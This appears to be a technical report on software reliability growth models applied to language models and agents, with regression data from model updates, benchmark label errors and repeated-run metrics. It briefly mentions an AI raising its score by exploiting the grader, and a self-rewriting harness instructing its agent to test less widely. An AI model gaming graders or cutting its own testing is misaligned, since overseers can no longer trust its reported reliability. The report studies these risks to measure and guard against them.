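The equal-fault models give the most optimistic predictions because they imply 164 faults in total, of which 34 remain. They also fit the middle of the table worst, giving a mean time of 560 at the 100th failure, compared with the estimate of 776.

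The power law isn't necessarily right either. Fitting it to the rows for 40 and 80 failures gives $\beta = 0.59$ and a forecast of 171 failures by time 74,364. There were 130, so the program improved faster than forecast. Littlewood and Strigini say nobody can tell in advance which model will suit a given program. They recommend running several on the same data and checking how well each one predicted the failures that came next.

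### Why returns diminish

Some faults cause failures much more often than others, and testers tend to find those first. As developers fix these faults, the remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing each one prevents fewer failures.

In mathematical terms, a fault that causes failures at rate $\phi_i$ is still undiscovered after time $t$ with probability $e^{-\phi_i t}$. If all repairs work, the expected failure rate is

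$$\lambda(t) = \sum_i \phi_i\, e^{-\phi_i t}$$

A fault contributes little to the expected failure rate if its own rate is high, because testers have almost certainly found it, or very low, because it hardly ever causes a failure. The largest contribution, $1/(et)$, comes from a fault with $\phi_i = 1/t$, which is expected to cause about one failure in all the testing so far. So a program that started with $N$ faults has an expected failure rate of at most $N/(et)$, whatever the rates of the individual faults. With 1,000 faults and 100,000 hours of testing, that is 0.0037 failures an hour.

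The best-known evidence that faults differ this much is Adams's study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Customers encounter such faults because many of them run the same product. With 5,000 machines in use, each of these faults causes a failure about once a year.

Zhao calculates that fixing 100 faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year on one machine. Fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many. The number of bugs fixed is therefore a poor guide to reliability.

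### The Nagel and Skrivan programs

Butler and Finelli asked whether growth models could avoid the million-year life tests that they had calculated for flight software. They used an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had measured the failure probability per input of six programs at successive stages of debugging. For one program, A1, it fell as follows:

| Bugs removed | Failure probability per input |
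|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the failure probabilities, $\ln p = 0.236 - 1.415\,n$, implies that each repair cuts the failure probability by about 76%. The Musa–Okumoto model also assumes a constant proportional reduction per repair.

A failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission, with ten inputs a second, requires a failure probability of $2.78\times10^{-15}$ per input. On the fitted line, program A1 reaches this after 23 repairs. The 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about $10^{14}$ inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take some 340,000 years, and finding the earlier bugs would add about a third to that time. For the other five programs, the number of repairs ranges from 9 to 58, and the time to find the last bug ranges from 45,000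 to 680,000 years. A simple life test would take 1.14 million years to produce one expected failure, so for A1 the growth model shortens testing by a factor of two or three.

Much of the line's steepness comes from the first two steps, where the failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0026. Over the last four rows, each repair cut the probability by only about 35%. If that slower rate continued, A1 would need 68 repairs, and the last bug alone would take 1.1 million years to find. The wait is very long on either line because the last bug to be fixed has a failure probability not far above the target.

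Butler and Finelli also consider a system that receives one input a minute in real use and that testers can run 1,000 times faster. For a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, finding the last bug would take between 19 and 66 years. Running a thousand copies of an AI agent in parallel could cut this to between one and four weeks, but testers would still have to pay for about 22 billion runs for A1.

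### What counts as a repair to a language model

Pan and colleagues argue that growth models can apply to AI systems too, if engineers reinterpret some of the terms. Repairs include retraining the model, revising its policies and tightening the checks on an agent's actions. Exposure might be measured in task-hours or tool calls. They propose modeling $N(t)$, the number of failures up to time $t$, with the versions of the model, the tools, the memory rules and the document collection as explanatory variables. An engineer could then compare the failure rate before and after each change.

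When an AI system changes itself, each change it keeps should count as a repair, with its own version number, independent testing and a comparison of $N(t)$ before and after. A person should confirm consequential changes. Pan and colleagues recommend these precautions because an update can damage earlier abilities, and because a higher score may come from exploiting the grader.

Reliability can be compared before and after a change even if faults can't be counted, but a forecast also needs future repairs to work roughly as past ones did. The invoice systems from the start of this report show why this condition can be hard to meet. System A fails on all foreign-currency invoices, which is much like an ordinary software fault, and a developer can add a currency converter without changing how it handles domestic invoices. System B fails on a random 5% of invoices and has no specific fault to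 remove. Its developer might retrain the model or rewrite the prompt, but either could change the behaviour on every invoice, including those it already handles well.

### Right answers lost in model updates

Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted them in updates of openly available language models. These are their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

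| Update | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Old right answers | Lost after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +9.2 | 1,075 | 45 (4.2%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +35.6 | 657 | 32 (4.9%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | +4.8 | 1,047 | 85 (8.1%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to Mistral 0.3 | +12.7 | 559 | 132 (23.6%) |

Every update raised the average score but also introduced errors on some questions that the old model had got right. In the Qwen3 update, these made up more than a third of the new model's errors. They would have surprised a user who had learned where the old model fails.

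Difficulty for the old model only partly explains which questions were lost. On GSM8K, the old model had lower confidence on a lost question than on a retained one only 54% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

These models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest dates from April 2025. Sheng and Lu also ran each question only once per version, always taking the most probable next token. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times per version to check what single runs miss. In the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, single runs showed 329 questions as changed, but about a quarter of those had not changed reliably over ten runs. Single runs also missed about 40% of the reliable changes. These shares are approximate because Cacioli's totals for this pair don't all agree.

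From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average rose by 2.8 points, but 254 questions got worse while 306 improved, and the median change was nine runs in ten. Qwen 3 did worse in law but better in economics, physics and psychology. Cacioli also swapped the version labels at random and found that chance could produce as many as 254 losses. Swapping labels turns a loss into a gain but doesn't remove the change, so this tests whether losses are unusually common compared with gains. It doesn't test whether individual questions changed, as a question does when it goes from nine right answers in ten to none.

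Larger commercial models regress too. *ReCatcher* (2025), a tool for comparing code-writing models, found that GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at avoiding missing declarations and imports. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check of several Claude models, in which some newer versions failed at structured-data tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The article suggests an unannounced change to the service as the cause, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference, and one run a day isn't enough to distinguish the two.

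*CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing regression tests, compares groups of related cases instead of relying on a single newly failing test.

### Changes to prompts and tools

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and edit the agent's harness, which is the set of instructions, tools and checks around the model. These edits look more like conventional repairs, but their effects can also spread beyond the fault being fixed. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that edits harnesses automatically. On a benchmark of telecom tasks, the system added a sixth reminder to an agent's prompt, and compliance fell from 94.7% to 80.7% because the rules conflicted. The system was supposed to reject edits that broke working tasks, but it counted a task as passed if either of two attempts succeeded. An agent that complies 80.7% of the time would pass such a check about 96% of the time if the attempts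 were independent.

*Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) found that harnesses that rewrite themselves often improve on one type of task and get worse at earlier ones. In one case, after commands repeatedly timed out, the harness added instructions for the agent to stop retrying them and to test less widely. These instructions may help with slow tasks but harm performance on tasks that need thorough testing. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) measured losses on earlier tasks as developers changed the harness. The largest loss for each type of change was 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills, and 34.7% for the pool of agents.

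*SEAGym* (2026), a test environment for self-improving agents, also points out that an overall score can hide such losses. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) proposes accepting an update only if it helps with current tasks and preserves performance on earlier ones. This rule is sensible, but the telecom case shows that the check must be able to detect a moderate decline.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 failures and their fixes over six weeks in which three agent tools worked on the author's personal documents and scripts. After 39 of the fixes, the same kind of failure happened again. After 8, it did not recur for at least a week. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown. At least 33% of the fixes therefore did not prevent a recurrence, whereas the Jelinski–Moranda model assumes that every fix does.

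Stale documentation was the largest category, with 48 failures. Each new automatic check stopped one narrow form of it, and within one to nine days another form appeared. The documents kept changing, which created new errors as fast as the checks removed old ones. Reliability growth models that assume a fixed stock of faults cannot describe this pattern. Some fixes also caused new problems. For example, a timer meant to keep files up to date sometimes created conflicts while agents were working on them.

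Even the trend in this log is misleading. The author found 35 of the 118 failures in two audits on a single day, so a curve fitted to the dates would show the system suddenly getting worse when only the search had become more thorough.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five of the old failures on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with each fix and three times without. The agent carried out four of the tasks, and in three of them the failure never occurred, even without the fix, so the newer model may have made the fix unnecessary. But three successes are weak evidence, since a system that fails 63% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. In the fourth task, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without the automatic check, and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

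Growth models have the best chance of applying in the fourth case, because the fault was specific and ordinary code caught it. By contrast, a written instruction about estimating run times made no difference to an older model, which overestimated them in two runs out of three with or without it.

### Whether evidence survives an update

If an update can affect any behaviour, the rule that affected parts need retesting means the tester has to start over after every update. Zhao also ties a reliability claim to the version of the grader, because a new grader can change the measured reliability of an unchanged service. Developers who update every few weeks will want to know how much of the old evidence they can still use.

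Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, treat the failure probabilities of similar products as separate draws from one unknown distribution. A good record for earlier products is evidence that low values are likely in that distribution, which raises confidence in a new product. In their examples the increase is modest, even when the earlier products were very reliable. Assessors usually have a lot of data on a few products, and more data on an old product doesn't show how much products differ.

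Their model treats the assessor as having no reason to expect one product to be better than another. An update to a language model usually has more in common with its predecessor than that, and a developer can compare the two directly. Let $r$ be the probability that the old version succeeds on a demand and the new one fails. Every failure of the new version is either such a regression or a failure on a demand where the old version failed as well, so

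$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + r$$

Suppose a long record shows that the old version fails less than once in 10,000 demands. To show that $r$ is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the developer must run both versions on 2,995 fresh demands without finding a regression. But 2,995 successes by the new version would be enough to show, at the same confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, so the old record doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

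Comparing the two versions' answers can reduce grading, however. If the output is a set of invoice fields, a program can make the comparison, and a person only has to check the invoices where the answers differ. If the versions disagree on 2% of invoices, the person checks 60 instead of 2,995. This saves money when checking an answer costs more than running the system. It doesn't work as well for essays or conversations, where two good answers rarely match.

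The smallest loss in the GSM8K table, 2.6% of right answers, is 26 times a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Routine tasks may suffer less than school mathematics did in those small models, but even a tenth of that loss would exceed the target. A record from before a model update therefore can't support a claim of 1 in 1,000 without a new test.

### Data that would test the transfer

Pan and colleagues present fits of reliability growth models for driverless cars and for an image classifier that its developers retrained under attack. The classifier's accuracy sometimes fell before it recovered. For agents, they say, the field data needed for such a fit is missing. It would have to record each failure together with the amount of use, the software versions and the corrective action.

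A fair test would also need a definition of failure and a grader that stay the same across versions. Researchers could then draw fresh routine tasks for each version from the same operational profile, fit several growth models to the results from early versions, and forecast the failure rate of the next one. The growth models would have to predict more accurately than a forecast that the next version will be as reliable as the current one. Harness repairs and new AI models would be worth testing separately, since harness repairs are more likely to resemble the removal of a single fault.

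Such a test would be expensive for reliable systems. Researchers would need about 47,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that an update cut the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. At a dollar a run, the illustrative price used earlier for agent tasks, testing each version would cost $47,000 before grading.

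## Tests of language models on easy questions

Most published evidence on how often language models get easy questions wrong comes from old benchmarks, whose questions were hard for the models of a few years ago. It is hard to tell how many of the remaining errors are the model's rather than the result of mistakes in the questions or the answer key.

### Why benchmarks retire at 95%

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) describes the typical life cycle of a benchmark. Researchers build it around something that models can't yet do, so early scores are below 50%. Scores then rise and level off, often at 90% to 95%. Researchers call the benchmark saturated, attribute the remaining errors to bad labels (wrong official answers) or ambiguous questions, and move on to a harder one. On GSM8K, the school mathematics set from the previous section, the best reported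 accuracy rose from about 34% in 2021 to 96.8% in 2024. Some developers have since stopped reporting GSM8K scores.

This is reasonable for measuring capability, since a model that gets 95% of school mathematics questions right can clearly do school mathematics. But a model that scores 95% could have a true failure rate of 5% or of almost zero, depending on whether the remaining errors come from the model or from faulty test questions. An office that sends the model 100 such questions a day could therefore see five failures a day or hardly any.

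In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of new questions in the style of GSM8K, to find out whether the models had memorized the GSM8K questions. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions, but many of the leading ones showed little sign of memorization. According to Scale Labs, each question was reviewed, solved a second time and independently audited. The top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 96.6%, plus or minus about one point, and the leaderboard has been out of use since January 2025.

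### Cleaning fifteen old benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues tried to find out whether these errors came from the models or the benchmarks. They took samples from fifteen old benchmarks, removed the faults, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. The samples covered school mathematics, logic puzzles, tables, reading comprehension, ambiguous pronouns and yes-or-no questions about pictures.

They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong official answers and dropped faulty questions. For example, one dropped problem asks how far a frog jumped, but states only that the grasshopper jumped two inches farther than the grasshopper. They relabelled all the picture questions.

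In total they dropped 662 of 3,662 questions, or 18%. More than half of these were picture questions, which came in pairs, so that one ambiguous question removed two. Among the 3,062 text questions they dropped 10% and corrected the answers to another 26. This table shows eight of the sets, with the errors that four models made on the cleaned questions:

| Set | Faulty questions in the sample | Clean questions | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
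|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 10% | 273 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9% | 274 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 1% | 268 | 1 | 21 | 20 | 2 |
| Object counting | 5% | 191 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 15% | 173 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 36% | 164 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 35 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 19% | 209 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
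| Winograd (pronouns) | 3% | 195 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 14 |

These were leading models in January 2025 but are now several generations old, so the error counts are out of date. The faults in the original questions still affect anyone who uses the uncleaned versions.

Both explanations for the missing 5% were partly right. Faulty questions caused more than half of the apparent errors on eight of the fourteen text sets, and about half on GSM8K. Across the 24 models and settings tested, the average number of errors on GSM8K fell from 10.1 on the original 300 questions to 5.2 on the clean 274, a genuine failure rate of 1.9%. On the pronoun questions, cleaning only lowered the average from 16.6 errors to 15.0.

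Vendrow and colleagues write that on most of the tasks no model was perfect, but in their results at least one model got everything right on ten of the fifteen sets. The exceptions were GSM8K, high school mathematics, SQuAD 2.0, and the pronoun and picture sets.

Some of the genuine errors occur on simple problems. In one GSM8K problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. The host has invited 16 people and each bag costs $2, so the answer is $24. Ten of the models answered $18, apparently because they subtracted the no-shows a second time. A majority vote among those models would have produced the same wrong answer. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that models from different families also gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. The models in a vote therefore can't be assumed to make independent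 errors.

SQuAD 2.0 deliberately includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, to test whether models will respond that there is no answer. One such question follows a passage about marking utility lines before digging, and asks what digging a foundation prevents damage to. Most models answered "utility lines", which is wrong because digging doesn't prevent damage to anything. That answer might still have satisfied a user who had worded the question that way by mistake.

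### What a perfect score rules out

Vendrow and colleagues define a model's reliability frontier as the hardest set on which it scores 100%. By the zero-failure formula, a model with a perfect score on 100 questions could still have a failure rate of up to 3.0%, at 95% confidence. This upper bound falls to 2.0% for 150 questions and 1.1% for 274. The best result on GSM8K was one error in 274, which gives a bound of 1.7%. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their smaller sets can hardly distinguish a failure rate of zero from one of 1%.

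The size of a test set affects where the frontier appears to be. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without an error, but only a 6% chance of answering 274 without one. Testing many models also makes it more likely that at least one gets a perfect score by luck. Two of the 24 models and settings answered all 273 SVAMP questions correctly, but one or two would be expected to do so even if every one of the 24 had a 1% chance of failing each question.

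The whole cleaned collection has 3,000 questions, just over the 2,995 needed to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000. A model would have to answer all of them correctly, and the claim would apply only to this mixture of word problems and questions about pronouns and pictures. To support the same claim for school mathematics alone, the GSM8K set would have to be eleven times as large.

### Faults that cleaning leaves behind

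Inspecting only the questions that at least one model missed saves a lot of work, but Vendrow and colleagues point out that it leaves faulty questions undetected when every model gave the official answer.

Vendrow and colleagues found 27 faulty questions in their GSM8K sample, but these account for only about five errors per model. On the other 22 or so, the typical model gave the official answer anyway, either because it guessed what the writer meant or because it had seen the question in training. If models match faulty answers that often, every model probably gave the official answer to some other faulty questions. *KisMATH* (2025) looked for faults in 1,000 GSM8K questions by checking where one strong model, OpenAI's o3, disagreed with the official answers. It found 20, or 2%, compared with 9% for Vendrow and colleagues. Vendrow and colleagues may have applied stricter standards, but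 a single strong model also exposes fewer faults than a group of models that make different mistakes.

An undetected error in a test's answer key can raise or lower scores. Every model that gives the wrong official answer is marked correct, so a better model that gives the right answer may be the only one marked wrong.

Human checkers also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their mathematics labels with those of an earlier project that employed 14 experts. The labels differed on one question, where Vendrow and colleagues say an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. One disputed label in 100 is still ten times a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

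Researchers have continued to find bad labels in other benchmarks. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied a statistical model to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks to flag suspicious labels. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, as were 3% of the unflagged items. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reviewed public benchmarks for extracting data from documents, a task similar to the invoice work described earlier. All of them contained substantial errors, and many of the models' apparent mistakes were mistakes in the answer key.

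The effect can be larger on difficult questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts corrected 29 questions in a set of 50 physics questions and dropped one. The average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with no change to the model or the automatic grader.

### From single errors to classes of failure

Few errors remained once the bad labels were gone. Vendrow and colleagues read these errors one at a time and traced two of them to general patterns.

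One DROP question gives a passage describing a Russian blockade of Azov and the Treaty of Constantinople, and asks which happened second. Several models correctly worked out that the blockade came first, but then gave it as their answer. To find out whether this was a fluke, researchers had GPT-4o write 50 short historical passages, and asked about the order of two events in each. They asked each question twice, swapping the order in which it named the events, for a total of 100 questions.

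Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small got more than 85% of these questions wrong, far worse than guessing. Many other models were wrong at least 25% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro had made only 7 errors in 209 questions (3.3%) on DROP as a whole, so its overall score did not reveal how often it would fail on this ordinary form of question.

The second pattern appeared in two similar errors among the seven that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made on the cleaned SVAMP and GSM8K questions. One question asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classrooms of 66 students each. Claude correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then said that there can't be a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738.

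The team generated more questions of this kind from three templates, all with whole-number answers. When the answer was a prime number, Claude rounded it up 20% of the time. It made this mistake less often as the number of divisors increased. A user could hardly have anticipated this weakness, since people don't usually sort bus problems by whether the answer is prime.

In both cases, one or two errors in a benchmark of a few hundred questions led to the discovery of a class of routine inputs with a failure rate of 20% or more. Finding such classes is a good use for a small clean benchmark, even if it can't support a claim about rare failures. But it can only find classes that are represented in the sample. If a class makes up 0.1% of the questions, a random sample of 274 misses it about three times in four.

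### Whether errors follow human difficulty

A user who can't test every class might rely on common sense about which questions are easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They gave 32 models, released between 2020 and 2023, five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, city locations, science questions, and practical text transformations such as extracting the domain from an email address. They worded each task 15 ways. Difficulty ratings from 0 to 100 came from a study with human participants and were meant to represent the percentage of people who would fail.

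On average, accuracy fell as human-judged difficulty rose, and the correlation was strong for almost every model and task. But models also failed on the easiest questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

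Newer models were also less likely to decline to answer and more likely to give a plausible but wrong answer instead. In a second study, participants checked the models' output. Zhou and colleagues considered the combination of model and checker safe only for easy additions and a fairly wide range of anagrams, where few errors went undetected.

In some of these tests, however, "easy" only means easier than the rest of the set, because the difficulty levels contain equal numbers of questions. One question, the easiest of the three examples in the article, is to name the largest city within 27 km of Toronto. It has a rating of 91.7, so the average person would be expected to fail it about nine times in ten. Failing such a question is weak evidence about performance on routine work. The additions and short anagrams are better evidence, since a three-letter anagram has a rating of only 18.

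Zhou and colleagues note that they left out models with external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Their results still show why a strong correlation between errors and difficulty isn't enough to make a model reliable on easy questions. A model that fails on 5% of easy questions and 95% of hard ones follows human difficulty very closely, but its answers to easy questions still need to be checked.

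### Changing the names and numbers

Another way to test easy questions is to change details that shouldn't matter. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. This gave them 50 tests of 100 questions, which they used on 25 models. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant detail. These are some of their results, in percent correct:

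| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They stressed that each model's score varied widely between the 50 tests, and that 21 of the 25 models scored noticeably better on the original questions than on the typical new test. They suggested that the original questions may have leaked into the training data.

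In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) accepted that leaked questions might explain lower scores on the new versions, but criticized the statistical analysis. They pointed out that scores on 100 questions vary by chance. If a model fails each question with probability 0.05, the standard deviation of its score is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}$, or 2.2 points. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

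The drop in the average is also uncertain, because the score on the original 100 questions is subject to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated that score as exact. They now concede that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, which they don't share.

The new numbers may also be harder. In the one example template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed, the original problem involves 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models make mistakes in sums of various lengths. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the larger numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply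 that the models they checked add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

For a claim about reliability, it doesn't matter much whether a wrong answer comes from bad reasoning or bad arithmetic. The variation between tests is more useful, because it helps to distinguish a few hopeless questions from failures that could happen anywhere. Let $q_t$ be the chance that GPT-4o fails on a random version of template $t$. If the templates fail independently, the number of failures in a test has mean $\sum q_t$ and variance $\sum q_t(1-q_t)$. GPT-4o averaged 5.1 failures with a variance of $1.87^2 \approx 3.5$, so

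$$\sum_t q_t^2 \approx 5.1 - 3.5 = 1.6$$

A template that fails every time contributes 1 to this sum, so there can be at most one or two of them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at least $5.1^2/1.6$, or about 16, templates fail at least sometimes. These figures are rough because 50 tests don't determine a variance precisely, but they suggest that broken templates explain less than a third of GPT-4o's failures. Like System B in the invoice example, GPT-4o got the same question right with some numbers and wrong with others, so a list of questions it had failed would have been of limited use.

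### Irrelevant details

Adding an irrelevant detail to the questions caused the largest drops in accuracy, over 65 percentage points for one small model and 32 for GPT-4o. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

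Whether these are failures depends on how one reads the questions. A person who mentions five small kiwis may just be chatty, or may want to leave them out. In another example, a customer plans to donate some of the loaves and muffins in an order. The task is to find how much more the loaves cost than the muffins, and the donations could conceivably matter.

A replication in March 2026 tried to separate the clear cases from the ambiguous ones. Because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their irrelevant details, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each was truly irrelevant. Across all the questions, scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 questions, or 12%. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero to two points lower than without the added details, and no difference was statistically significant.

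This is good evidence that much of the original effect came from ambiguity. GPT-4o was also in the 2024 study, so newer models can't explain its recovery. But the filter was very strict. It rejected a remark that the same bags had held 8 kg each last season, which most people would ignore. The filter may also be circular. If language models tend to misread the same remarks, a model acting as judge will label those remarks ambiguous and remove the questions that other models fail. When Claude Opus judged the details instead, it kept 36% of them and the drops were still not significant, which makes this explanation less likely. However, with only 117 questions, even a perfect score would leave a failure rate of up to 2.5% plausible.

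### Reasoning models and tools

Many of the models in these studies answered without the long internal reasoning that later became standard, and none had a calculator. Those limits alone do not show that newer models have stopped making such errors.

The results from January 2025 support this for mathematics. On the six cleaned mathematics sets, which total 1,236 questions, GPT-4o made 33 errors. The reasoning model o1 made 3, a failure rate of 0.24% with an upper bound of 0.63%. Reasoning helped less with language. On the pronoun questions, o1 made 5 errors and o3-mini made 14, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, made 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was among those that named the blockade of Azov as the later event.

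A calculator would prevent some errors but not others. The early reasoning model o1-preview added up ten small numbers in an object-counting question and got 14 instead of 15, which a calculator would have fixed. But Claude had already divided correctly when it wrongly rounded up the number of buses, and the models that answered $18 for the gift bags chose the wrong calculation but made no arithmetic mistake.

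NC-Bench's *Matches sentence count*, a small leaderboard without a named author, includes ten simple tasks about the number of sentences in a text. In its 2026 results, several recent reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score 100%, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. But ten passes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports results on HumanEval-X, a set of short programming exercises from the early 2020s. The best single model solved between 91.3% and 97.4% of them, depending on the programming language. Nobody has cleaned these sets as described above, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors come from the model and how many from faulty questions, as it was with GSM8K at 95%.

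The corrected physics questions also show that a strong model, even with reasoning and tools, can fail on problems it is able to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each of the 49 questions four times and solved 48 of them at least once. On those 48, it failed in 21 of 192 runs, or 11%. These problems are difficult, so the rate does not measure reliability on routine ones.

Current models probably fail much less often on school mathematics than GPT-4o did, perhaps less than once in 1,000 questions. A tester would need about 3,000 new questions with reliable answers to show a rate that low. Checking that many answers by hand would cost far more than running the models on the questions.

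Programs can supply correct answers with much less work. Vendrow and colleagues found no faults in two of their three logic sets, whose questions came from a program. But tests generated this way support narrower claims. For example, three thousand bus problems from three templates would show how often a model rounds up when it shouldn't, but very little about the rest of school mathematics.

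## Tests that give agents the same task many times

A test with one run per task can't distinguish the two invoice systems described earlier, since both can score 95%. If a tester runs every invoice several times, System A fails on the same foreign-currency invoices each time, while System B fails on different ones. Several groups have tested agents this way since 2024.

### Two ways to count repeated runs

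pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. It suits programming problems, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") for work such as customer service, where each customer gets only one attempt. It is the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, again averaged over tasks. With a single run, both measures equal the average success rate, or accuracy.

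If a tester runs each task $n$ times and it succeeds $c$ times, the unbiased estimates are

$$\text{pass}^k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{mean}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{mean}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The first fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs that contain only successes. Suppose a task succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. Of the 28 possible pairs of runs, 15 contain two successes and 27 contain at least one, so the task contributes 0.54 to pass^2 and 0.96 to pass@2. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.75 would give 0.56 for pass^2, and estimates made that way are too high on average.

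Agents with the same average accuracy can have very different values of pass^k. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task, its accuracy is 90% and its pass^8 is $0.9^8$, or 43%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its accuracy and pass^8 are both 90%. In general, an agent with accuracy $a$ has a pass^k between $a^k$, when all tasks are equally hard for it, and $a$, when it either always succeeds or always fails on each task.

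| Accuracy | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% | 60% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Some people object that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, and Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model with perfect accuracy. The table supports both points, since the way failures are distributed hardly matters at 99.9% accuracy but changes pass^8 by a factor of two at 90%. The accuracy has to be measured on the tasks the user cares about, not on a harder benchmark.

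### tau-bench

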